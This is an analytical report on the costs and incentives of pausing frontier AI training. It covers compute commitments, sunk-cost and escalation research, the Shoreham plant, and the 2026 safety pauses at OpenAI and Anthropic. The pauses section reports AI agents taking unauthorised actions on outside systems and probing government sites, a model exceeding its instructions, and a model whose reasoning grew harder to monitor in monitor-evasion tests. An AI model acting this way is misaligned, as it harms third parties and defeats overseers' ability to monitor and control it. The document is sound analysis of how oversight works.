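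The $895.4 billion total in the 2 November amendment overstates how much Anthropic is certain to pay. About $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. The other $682 billion or so, 76% of the total, is on firmer terms.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are the clearest example of a large commitment with an easy exit. Under the first agreements, signed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Later deals raised that to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After the initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. It would pay about $9 billion during the notice period,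 a small fraction of the $120.5 billion maximum. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose a lot of capacity within three months.

OpenAI and its partners have reworked their plans for Stargate, a programme of very large data centres that they announced in January 2025 with a target of $500 billion. Even the industry's best-known projects can change after their launch. But an announced plan is much easier to change than a signed lease, so Stargate is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could escape its minimum payments to Amazon or Google.

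A developer with spare capacity can sometimes rent it out, as SpaceX does. This works well while many companies want more compute. The commitments would be hardest to undo if demand for AI fell across the industry. Companies would most want to undo them then, but many developers would be trying to get rid of spare capacity at once, and few would find buyers.

### Compute as one interchangeable pool

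The cost of delaying a model depends heavily on whether its chips can be used for other work in the meantime. Anthropic holds daily meetings to allocate compute between model development, internal use and customers, according to the description of a podcast interview with its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao (Invest Like the Best, *Krishna Rao*, 2026). The company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs interchangeably.

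That flexibility takes work. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of the interview, mentions custom compilers, which translate code into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic has also built software that decides which chips and which cloud provider to use for each job. Forlini reports that the company says in its prospectus that this took years of investment.

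The pool is probably less flexible for large training runs than for smaller jobs. A frontier run needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while customers' requests can run on smaller groups of chips in many places. Moving chips from a paused run to customer service should therefore be easier than assembling scattered chips for a new run. Anthropic also has plenty of research that could use spare chips. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

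### What a two-week hold costs

Suppose a developer finds a worrying test result and wants to hold a model for 14 days while its staff investigate. The developer has a cluster that cost $40 billion and spreads that cost evenly over five years, an accounting method known as straight-line depreciation. The calculation is simple:

$40 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) = $21.9 million a day

If the whole cluster stands idle for 14 days, the hold costs about $307 million by this method. If the developer gives 80% of the chips other work, the cost falls to about $61 million.

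These figures show the scale of the spending, but they don't measure the cost of the hold. The developer has already bought the chips, which lose value as newer ones appear, whether or not anyone uses them. The $307 million of depreciation would therefore occur even without the hold. It is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover.

Anthropic must also make its minimum payments whether or not it delays. They total $70.7 billion for the coming year, which is about $194 million a day, or $2.7 billion over two weeks. A manager could easily mistake that $2.7 billion for the cost of a two-week delay.

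The true cost has two parts. The first is the value of whatever the idle chips could have done, which economists call an opportunity cost. The second is the profit that the developer loses because it releases the model later:

cost of a hold = days × (idle share × daily value of the best other use + daily profit lost)

The idle share is the fraction of the cluster that does nothing useful because of the hold. Chips that switch to equally valuable work add nothing to the cost, because the developer can do that work now and return to the held run afterwards. If the substitute work is worth less, the difference counts toward the cost.

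#### When compute is scarce and when it is idle

The value of the best other use varies with the market. If compute were so scarce that renting an equivalent cluster cost twice the daily depreciation, the value would be $43.8 million a day. If demand collapsed and nobody had a use for spare chips, it would be close to zero. The table shows the compute cost of a 14-day hold in each case, excluding any profit lost by releasing later.

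| Method | Whole cluster idle | 80% of chips given other work |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, the mistaken measure | $307 million | $61 million |
| True cost when compute is scarce | $614 million | $123 million |
| True cost when spare chips have no use | About zero | About zero |

Depreciation therefore understates the cost of waiting when the compute market is tight and overstates it when the market is slack. In a slack market, a hold could even save a little money, because idle chips use less electricity.

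Compute was in short supply in late 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, or about $54 million a day. The company said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts, and cited the expense as one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

In such a market, leaving chips idle is expensive because the developer may be renting others at a high price. But scarcity also makes idle chips easier to avoid, since every team wants more. A developer that pauses a run can save a checkpoint and give the chips to customers or other researchers the same day. The $614 million figure is therefore an extreme case, in which managers keep an entire cluster reserved for a run that is on hold.

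Many holds would not tie up a cluster, because a trained model waiting for release occupies few chips beyond those needed to test it. Almost all the cost of such a hold comes from releasing the model later.

#### Profit lost by a later release

The lost profit is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what the model would have earned if it had come out on time. Anthropic's accounts put its third-quarter revenue at about $184 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, a 14-day hold would cost about $258 million in sales. Compute for serving customers cost about 15% of revenue in the first half of the year. At that rate, the lost sales would have left about $220 million after paying for that compute.

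The 10% is an assumption, and the estimated cost changes in proportion to it. If a model raised revenue by 30%, the same hold would cost about $660 million. New models don't always bring in as much revenue as their popularity suggests, because developers often cut prices at release. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contract discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

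The estimate also assumes that the next model arrives on its original date, so the held model has two fewer weeks on sale. If every later model is also delayed by two weeks, the developer loses two weeks of extra profit from each generation. A hold that occupies only the testing team probably won't delay the next model much, because other researchers are already working on it. Pausing a large training run is more likely to delay the next model.

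Competition could make the loss larger. Customers who can leave without notice may try a rival's model during the hold, and some may stay with it, but they can return just as easily if the delayed model is better. The size of the effect depends on how close the rival models are in quality and whether one launches in the same two weeks.

A developer can then compare the cost with the harm the hold might prevent. A hold that costs $220 million pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a $22 billion loss by one percentage point. But the developer's calculation may differ from society's. If someone used a released model to help carry out a major cyberattack, many of the losses would fall on people who had no share in the profits from an early release.

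#### When commitments raise the true cost

Past spending should not affect a developer's decision to wait, but future payments can matter if they leave it short of cash. A developer that cannot pay its suppliers may have to borrow at a high rate, sell shares at a low price or give up capacity. Each day of waiting then costs it more than that day's lost revenue.

Some of Anthropic's financing could add to the cost of waiting. Google has offered up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request through December 2030, but Google can defer part of it if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short. A long delay to an important model could therefore reduce both Anthropic's revenue and its access to Google's money. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion that depend on how much compute capacity is in place.

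This is unlikely to matter for a two-week hold. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, and the Google financing is small compared with the company's $146.6 billion cushion. The risk would be greater for a delay of many months, or for a developer with similar commitments and much less cash.

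## Why organisations keep funding failing projects

In 1981 the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Denton called stopping it an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". But the $1.1 billion was a sunk cost, so it was gone whether or not the project continued. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) uses the speech to illustrate the sunk cost effect, in which people are more likely to continue something once they have put money, effort or time into it.

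Escalation of commitment is the broader term for continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. If AI managers are prone to it, they might give less weight to a bad test result near the end of an expensive model programme than to the same result at the start.

### Responsibility, sunk cost and completion

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw ran the best-known early experiment in 1976. Business students played a manager at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get research money, while others were told that a previous manager had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that went on to do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen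 division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failure when they feel a need to justify their own earlier decision.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts since 2021 to repeat this result, one with mixed results and one that failed.

Arkes and Blumer focused on the money already spent. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Forty-one students (85%) said the company should still spend the last 10% of the budget. Another 60 students were told about the same rival plane but had not started a project of their own, and only 10 of them (17%) would spend $1 million to develop one.

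The second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so Arkes and Blumer asked the question again with a budget of $10 million. Again 10 out of 60 said yes. But the new group had to pay the full $10 million for the plane, whereas the first group had to pay only $1 million more, so a student who ignored sunk costs could sensibly have said yes to the first group's offer and no to the new group's.

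The first group had also read that the project was nearly finished. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two influences by independently varying the amount spent and how complete the project was. Completion strongly affected people's willingness to continue, while the amount spent had little effect of its own. *The Consequences of Completion* describes many studies in which people gave more money to failing projects that were nearly finished. Its own three studies examine whether managers also become more willing to conceal bad news at that stage. Concealment would be a particular concern in AI development, where many safety results arrive late.

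Sunk costs may also affect people's forecasts. In another version of the airline experiment, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. In a separate experiment about two ski trips, training in economics made no difference, even when an economics professor handed out the question in class.

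#### Why past losses might encourage further spending

Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly with prospect theory, in which each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. They adapt an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which a blizzard begins just before a football game. Let v be the value a person attaches to a gain or loss, g the enjoyment of the game, c the misery of the storm and p the price of the ticket. Suppose the enjoyment exactly balances the misery, so that someone with a free ticket doesn't mind whether they go. Someone who paid for the ticket will still want to go, because

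v(g) + v(−(c + p)) > v(−p)

Suppose a loss of x dollars causes √x units of pain, the ticket cost $9, and the storm is as unpleasant as losing $16. The storm then causes 4 units of pain, and the game gives 4 units of pleasure. If the person who paid treats the ticket and the storm as a single $25 loss, going is worth 4 − √25 = −1 and staying at home is worth −√9 = −3. If they had already written off the $9, they would be indifferent, like the person with the free ticket.

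A second explanation is that people don't want to look wasteful. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether they would pay a bankrupt competitor $10,000 for a printing press much better than their own. Of the students told they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% said yes, compared with 53% of those told they had just spent it on a new press. The competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement in both cases. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to adopt a better training method just after paying for a large run with the old one.

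### Evidence from real decisions

Most of these experiments used imaginary money. Arkes and Blumer ran a more realistic test by randomly giving some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average for the first five plays, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season. The final sample had only 54 people, and even the first-half result was barely significant on a one-sided test.

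Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (2025) that a higher price could also have made the plays seem better. They avoided this problem by telling 1,806 people in advance that the price of entering a paid counting task would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Paying $2 more led people to spend 1.1 minutes longer on the task, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. In a second experiment, on YouTube, longer compulsory advertisements did not increase the time people spent on videos overall, partly because more people left before the video began.

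Both experiments measured how much people used something they had paid for, not whether they would put more money into a project. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, tested that decision with a two-stage investment and found no standard sunk cost bias. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the results even suggest that higher initial costs make people less committed.

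The best evidence from companies comes from Guenzel's *In Too Deep*, a study of mergers in which the buyer promised a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the agreement and the completion of such a deal, the buyer pays more for the same business. For example, a buyer that promised 10 million shares at $10 each would pay $108.5 million instead of $100 million if the market lifted its share price by 8.5%. Managers don't control the market, so these changes in cost are close to random.

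Buyers that had paid more because of such a rise were less likely to sell the business later. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these cost changes reduced the rate of sale by 8–9%. The effect was 30–50% smaller after the chief executive who had made the deal left, which fits Staw's idea about personal responsibility. The effect was also weaker in companies that were short of money.

Guenzel's result shows that sunk costs can influence experienced executives making large decisions, though the effect is much smaller than in the airline experiment. Other causes may matter more in any particular project. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research, compares the proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them, and describes sunk cost as one of many causes.

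### The Shoreham nuclear power plant

The pressures on a large organisation can build up over decades, whereas experiments last minutes. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) studies the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which spent more than $5 billion on a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, that never operated commercially. The paper finds support for a model in which the pressures change as a project ages. Expected profits dominate at first, psychological and social pressures follow, and eventually the organisation comes to depend on the project.

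LILCO's board approved a 540-megawatt plant in 1965 at an estimated cost of $124 million, according to a 1987 New York court opinion published by vLex. Ross and Staw put the estimate at $75 million when the company announced the project in 1966, and Molloy University's *L.I. How Did We Get Here?* gives $65 million. LILCO expected to open the plant in 1973, but then enlarged the design to 820 megawatts, which raised the estimate to $217 million and delayed the planned opening to 1975. At this stage the plant still looked like a way to meet growing demand for electricity, and the larger design suggests that LILCO expected to profit from it.

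By 1979 the cost had reached $1.5 billion. That March, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania increased public opposition to nuclear power. LILCO continued with its own plant, which its managers had long supported in public. Staw's theory predicts escalation when managers have such a record to defend, although we can't tell from the rising cost alone what these managers were thinking.

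The main obstacle in the 1980s was political. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents after an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* reports that the county executive changed his mind in May 1985 and ordered the county to cooperate, but that a judge ruled he lacked the authority. By then LILCO had built most of the plant but still could not open it.

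LILCO's finances also depended on what it could charge its customers. In 1985 state regulators decided that the company had spent about $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost imprudently and could not recover that money through electricity prices. Three of the seven commissioners wanted to disallow at least $1.875 billion. Abandoning the plant could have made recovering the rest much harder. Continuing might therefore have been LILCO's best chance of staying solvent, even if Long Island would have been better off without the plant.

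The Shoreham project ended when New York State made it affordable for LILCO to stop. Under a deal announced in May 1988, LILCO agreed to give up the plant for $1 and pay more than $400 million to dismantle it. In return, the state guaranteed LILCO electricity price increases of 5% a year for three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The state had also threatened to take over the company. A revised agreement followed on 28 February 1989, according to a court record published by Leagle. The New York State Comptroller later put the cost of building Shoreham at $5.6 billion and LILCO's closure, dismantling and property costs at $965 million.

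Shoreham's final cost was 45 times even LILCO's highest early estimate. US consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1966 and 1989, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Shoreham is an extreme case and can't show how often organisations escalate, but it shows that a project can continue for years after its original economic case has collapsed, and that the threat of financial ruin can sustain it as much as psychology can.

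### When continuing makes sense

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that people often have good reasons to take past spending into account. A team that has spent years on a problem may have learned that it is close to a solution. Suppliers and employees may be reluctant to work with a company that often abandons its projects. Past spending can also leave an organisation with too little money or time to start something else, which makes its current project the best remaining option.

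People may also use sunk costs to make up for poor memory. *Mnemonomics* (2011) treats a large past investment as a clue, for someone who has forgotten the details, that the project once looked promising. But information can also count against continuing. The same paper describes a study of geologists who became less willing to support a drilling project as the number of dry wells increased. Each dry well added to the sunk cost but also lowered the chance of finding oil.

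The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that the convincing organisational examples probably have other causes, such as competition. Shoreham partly supports this view, because LILCO had financial reasons to continue. Guenzel's evidence counts against it as a complete explanation, since random increases in purchase price should not change which businesses are worth keeping.

The simplest reason to continue a bad project is that it can become worth finishing once most of the money has been spent. Promoters can exploit this. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. "No one with any sense would abort a $2.5 billion construction project," he explained. This reasoning can be sound if the remaining cost is low enough, though Arkes and Blumer call it irrational.

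### Working out whether to stop

A decision-maker should compare what will happen after finishing with what will happen after stopping:

continue if V − R − H > A

V is the value of the finished project, R is the remaining cost, H is the expected harm from finishing it, and A is the value of stopping, for example from selling the equipment. None of these terms includes money already spent.

Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a project, needs another $100 million to finish it, and expects the result to be worth $150 million. It would get nothing if it stopped. The project as a whole is a very bad investment, since it will cost $1 billion to produce something worth $150 million. The company should still finish it, because the result is worth $50 million more than the remaining cost. The project became worth finishing once spending passed $850 million, because the remaining cost was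 then less than $150 million.

This rule depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost. If finishing costs 50% more than expected, the $50 million gain disappears. A company that underestimates the remaining cost every year can keep making decisions that look correct and still lose far more than the project was worth. It should therefore ignore the money it has spent but use its past overruns to correct the new estimate.

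Suppose finishing would also cause $80 million of expected harm. The $50 million gain becomes a $30 million loss, so the company should stop. But if the harm falls entirely on outsiders and the company doesn't count it, the company still expects to gain $50 million. It would finish the project even if someone had given it the unfinished project for free, so the sunk cost fallacy doesn't explain its choice, though an observer who knows it has already spent $900 million might think so.

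Whether the company counts the harm also affects how much it will pay for safety tests. Suppose the $80 million represents a 20% chance of $400 million in damage, and a perfect test could reveal whether the damage will occur. The table shows what that test is worth to the company before it spends the last $100 million.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Expected gain from finishing without a test | Decision without a test | Most the company would pay for the test |
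|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Finish | Nothing |
| 10% | $42 million | Finish | Nothing |
| 50% | $10 million | Finish | $30 million |
| All | −$30 million | Stop | $40 million |

A company that bears the full harm would use the test to finish in the 80% of cases where the project is safe. Its expected gain would be 0.8 × $50 million, or $40 million, instead of the zero it gets by stopping. A company that bears only 10% of the harm would lose $40 million if the damage occurred. That is less than the $50 million it gains by finishing, so it would finish even after a bad result. If a company bears less than 12.5% of the harm, no result can change its decision, so the test is worth nothing to it.

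In practice, people give some weight to harm to others. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which the sunk cost effect was smaller when the decision had harmful consequences for others. However, the researchers told participants about the harm, while an AI developer may have to pay for tests to discover it.

These causes need different remedies. A new manager, or an outside review like the one US law requires for weapons programmes with large cost increases, could correct a sunk cost error. Neither would help much if continuing the project does serve the company's interests but harms others. Making the company liable for the damage, or giving a regulator the power to stop the project, would address that problem.

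### How prone are training runs to escalation?

No experiment has tested escalation in frontier AI training. The table compares the conditions that seem to encourage it elsewhere with the features of a final training run.

| Condition | Does a final training run meet it? |
|---|---|
| Large sunk cost | Yes, up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| The people who chose the project decide whether to stop it | Probably, if the same leaders approve the run and the release |
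| Completion is close | Yes, in the last weeks of a run |
| Warning signs are slow or unclear | Partly: staff can measure loss throughout, but many safety results come late |
| The project lasts for years | No, a run lasts months |
| The equipment has no other use | No, the developer can give the chips other work |
| The organisation's survival depends on the project | Usually not for one run at a large company |

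Loss forecasts are probably the best protection against continuing a failing pretraining run, because they make it harder to defend than a power station whose performance nobody can test for ten years. Saved checkpoints and other uses for the chips also raise A, the value of stopping in the decision rule, and some developers have stopped runs early.

These protections are weaker for the model programme as a whole. A research leader who believes in a method can blame a disappointing run on bad luck and ask for a larger one. The commitment to the method could therefore last for years, even though each run is short. A developer could reduce this risk by asking someone who did not choose the method to decide whether to fund the next run.

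They also give little protection after training ends. By then the developer has paid for almost everything except serving the model to customers, so R is close to zero and even a modest expected profit favours release. If an evaluation then finds a dangerous ability, the case for withholding the model depends almost entirely on the harm the developer counts, including damage to its own reputation. Testing earlier checkpoints would provide some of that evidence while stopping could still save money.

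The closest AI equivalent of LILCO would be a developer that needed revenue from its next model to pay for its compute. Its managers could understand sunk costs and still feel unable to wait.

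## Training runs that were paused, delayed or abandoned

In 2025 and 2026 several AI developers stopped large projects after paying for much of the work, some because a model had disappointed them and others because they thought the work had become unsafe. This suggests that managers do not decide on sunk costs alone.

### Orion and Behemoth

OpenAI spent much of 2024 on a project called Orion, which it hoped would become GPT-5. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had carried out at least two large training runs and that both had fallen short of its researchers' hopes. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In April it announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and API access ended in July.

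Paying for a second large run after a disappointing first one could be escalation, or it could be a sensible second attempt if the first run taught the researchers what had gone wrong. Releasing the result is easier to defend, because OpenAI only had to consider whether customers would pay more than it cost to serve them. The company dropped the API version in under five months.

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. It had nearly two trillion parameters, far more than the other Llama 4 models. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. By July, according to The New York Times, Meta had finished training Behemoth, but it performed poorly in internal tests. Staff had stopped running new tests on it, and the leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab were discussing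 whether to abandon it.

Behemoth is good evidence against a strong sunk cost effect, because Meta discussed dropping the model after it had already paid for the run. The people who discussed this had only recently taken charge, which fits Guenzel's finding that companies are more willing to give up a bad acquisition after the chief executive who made it has left. Meta had already used Behemoth to help train its smaller models, so dropping it did not waste everything the company had spent.

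However, a company has commercial reasons to stop paying for a weak model. Its decision to do so doesn't show whether it would pause training for safety when a dangerous model might still be profitable.

### Four safety pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during tests. By the end of November each company had announced two interruptions to its training.

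| Company and start | What stopped | What continued | Time lost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs, and work that met new security rules | Two weeks for the models intended for release; longer for the largest run | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
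| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Most of the training had resumed by 1 September |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | Security work | 6 to 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and current products | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 |

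#### OpenAI's summer pause

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the systems in which models train and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence of how well the safeguards worked before the company tried a larger one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development work over safety.

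The company gave two reasons, the July incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reached that assessment on 7 August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown the same day. According to Fortune, OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level. It paused many Astra workloads but let others continue if they met the new security requirements.

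OpenAI's accounts of its motives differ in emphasis. In its August statement, the company listed the July incident first among the developments that made the work urgent, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident.

OpenAI wrote that the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity. According to Forkast, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new secure systems first, so other research probably bore more of the delay. In this case, the pause increased safety investment and gave safety work priority over other work.

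Astra came out 16 days after the August statement. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI therefore gave up little of Astra's revenue, though Axios reports that the company had slowed the release to add safety tests.

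Those tests gave mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based partly on the July incident, of whether a model exceeds its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI called this decline serious but still released Astra.

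Escalation theory predicts that decision when a warning arrives after most of the money has been spent. A company would also make it if it believed its other safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI had added monitoring that automatically stops suspicious activity. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

#### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training again after another incident on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the incident and the pause on 25 September. Micah Carroll, one of its safety leads, said that all inference for its most capable models had stopped, so nobody could run them. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps.

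OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had used AI agents to test its defences and fixed the flaws they found. The stoppage lasted six days counting from its announcement, or eleven counting from the incident.

Reuters does not mention the large reinforcement-learning run that was on hold in August. Resuming training can also mean continuing from the last checkpoint, returning to an earlier one or starting a new run. Continuing preserves the whole investment, whereas starting again writes off much of it, so a developer's choice would be a better test of whether sunk costs influence it than the pause itself.

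The September incident came 33 days after OpenAI had announced its improved safeguards, and Kahn concludes that they were insufficient. The incident shows that OpenAI had resumed some work before its controls were good enough, though managers may not have hurried the restart, since even careful engineers can miss a flaw. OpenAI said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

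#### Anthropic's summer pause

On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that for several weeks that summer it had stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems it uses for tests. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

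Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. These moves began in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), so the July disclosures can't have prompted all of them.

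The pause interrupted safety testing as well as training. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own evaluations. OpenAI's halt to all inference in September must have prevented most tests of the models it covered. Measured only by days of testing, safety investment would have fallen in both cases, even though the companies stopped to make the work safer.

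#### Anthropic's pretraining delay

The longest delay so far is to a run that has not yet begun, the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numerical values someone would need to steal to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

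Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work. Its other research and development can continue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

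Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a late start does not waste all of that time, since the run can use whatever researchers learn in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, six weeks of progress would make the same amount of compute about 13% more effective:

3^(42/365) ≈ 1.13

The real gain may be smaller, because Anthropic has moved some of the people who improve those methods to other work. Pausing mid-run offers less of this benefit, because methods are harder to change once training is under way.

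Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had earlier delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. The model was already usable, so the delay directly postponed revenue, though Anthropic had far less money at stake then.

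### How much the pauses count against escalation

A pause is a weak test of the escalation hypothesis. The developer can continue from a checkpoint two weeks later without writing anything off, so even a manager with a strong sunk cost bias might agree to pause. Discarding a powerful, nearly finished model because it was dangerous would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

A pause or delay is also more informative when the company has already spent more. Anthropic had not begun the run it delayed, so it had paid only for preparation and experiments. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was also described as "planned", although the company may already have paid to pretrain the model it meant to use. The two-week stop in the summer is more informative because OpenAI had already paid to pretrain the models involved and was preparing them for customers.

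Outside pressure also gave the companies reason to stop. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident could have frightened investors. Under the decision rule in the previous section, the July incidents increased the share of the expected harm that the companies themselves would bear, so they may have stopped because stopping had become more profitable than continuing.

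Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says that no incident caused it. But it came after months of public alarm, and he was asking for laws that would slow the whole industry. Accepting a delay first makes that request more credible, and could also benefit Anthropic commercially if the laws then slowed its competitors.

Sunk cost clearly did not decide these cases, but it might still influence how long a pause lasts, how much work stops and how strong a warning managers need before they act. The rule in OpenAI's framework may have reduced its influence on the last of these, because the company wrote the rule before it knew which model would reach the threshold or how much that model would cost.

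### Whether a safety pause can hide a disappointing run

A developer with a disappointing run has a reason to call a delay a safety measure, because that sounds more responsible and may worry investors less. Liu reports that some internet users raised this possibility after OpenAI's August announcement. They asked whether other companies would copy the explanation whenever a run went badly, and noted that several managers had recently left OpenAI. The departures are weak evidence for this, since managers leave for many reasons.

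OpenAI's operating loss was growing at the time, from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while its revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic. These problems gave the company a reason to seek a flattering explanation for any delay, but they also made a real delay more expensive.

Astra's results mostly count against the suspicion that OpenAI was hiding a failed model. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, compared with Sol's 83.0%. Its result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, was less impressive. According to figures OpenAI published, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Even so, a company trying to hide a failed model would be unlikely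 to release it two weeks later.

The suspicion is harder to test for the large run that OpenAI put on hold, because outsiders had no finished model to examine. Small experiments might have suggested that the run would plateau at low performance, or they might equally have shown rapid progress and made the company more cautious. OpenAI's public statement would fit either result.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar question about Anthropic's delay, asking whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capability work to safety, which is a sacrifice for the company. This is good reason to believe safety work has increased, but it doesn't show that pretraining would otherwise have started in November. A third thought an employee would expose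 a false claim made so publicly, which is plausible but depends on someone being willing to risk speaking out.

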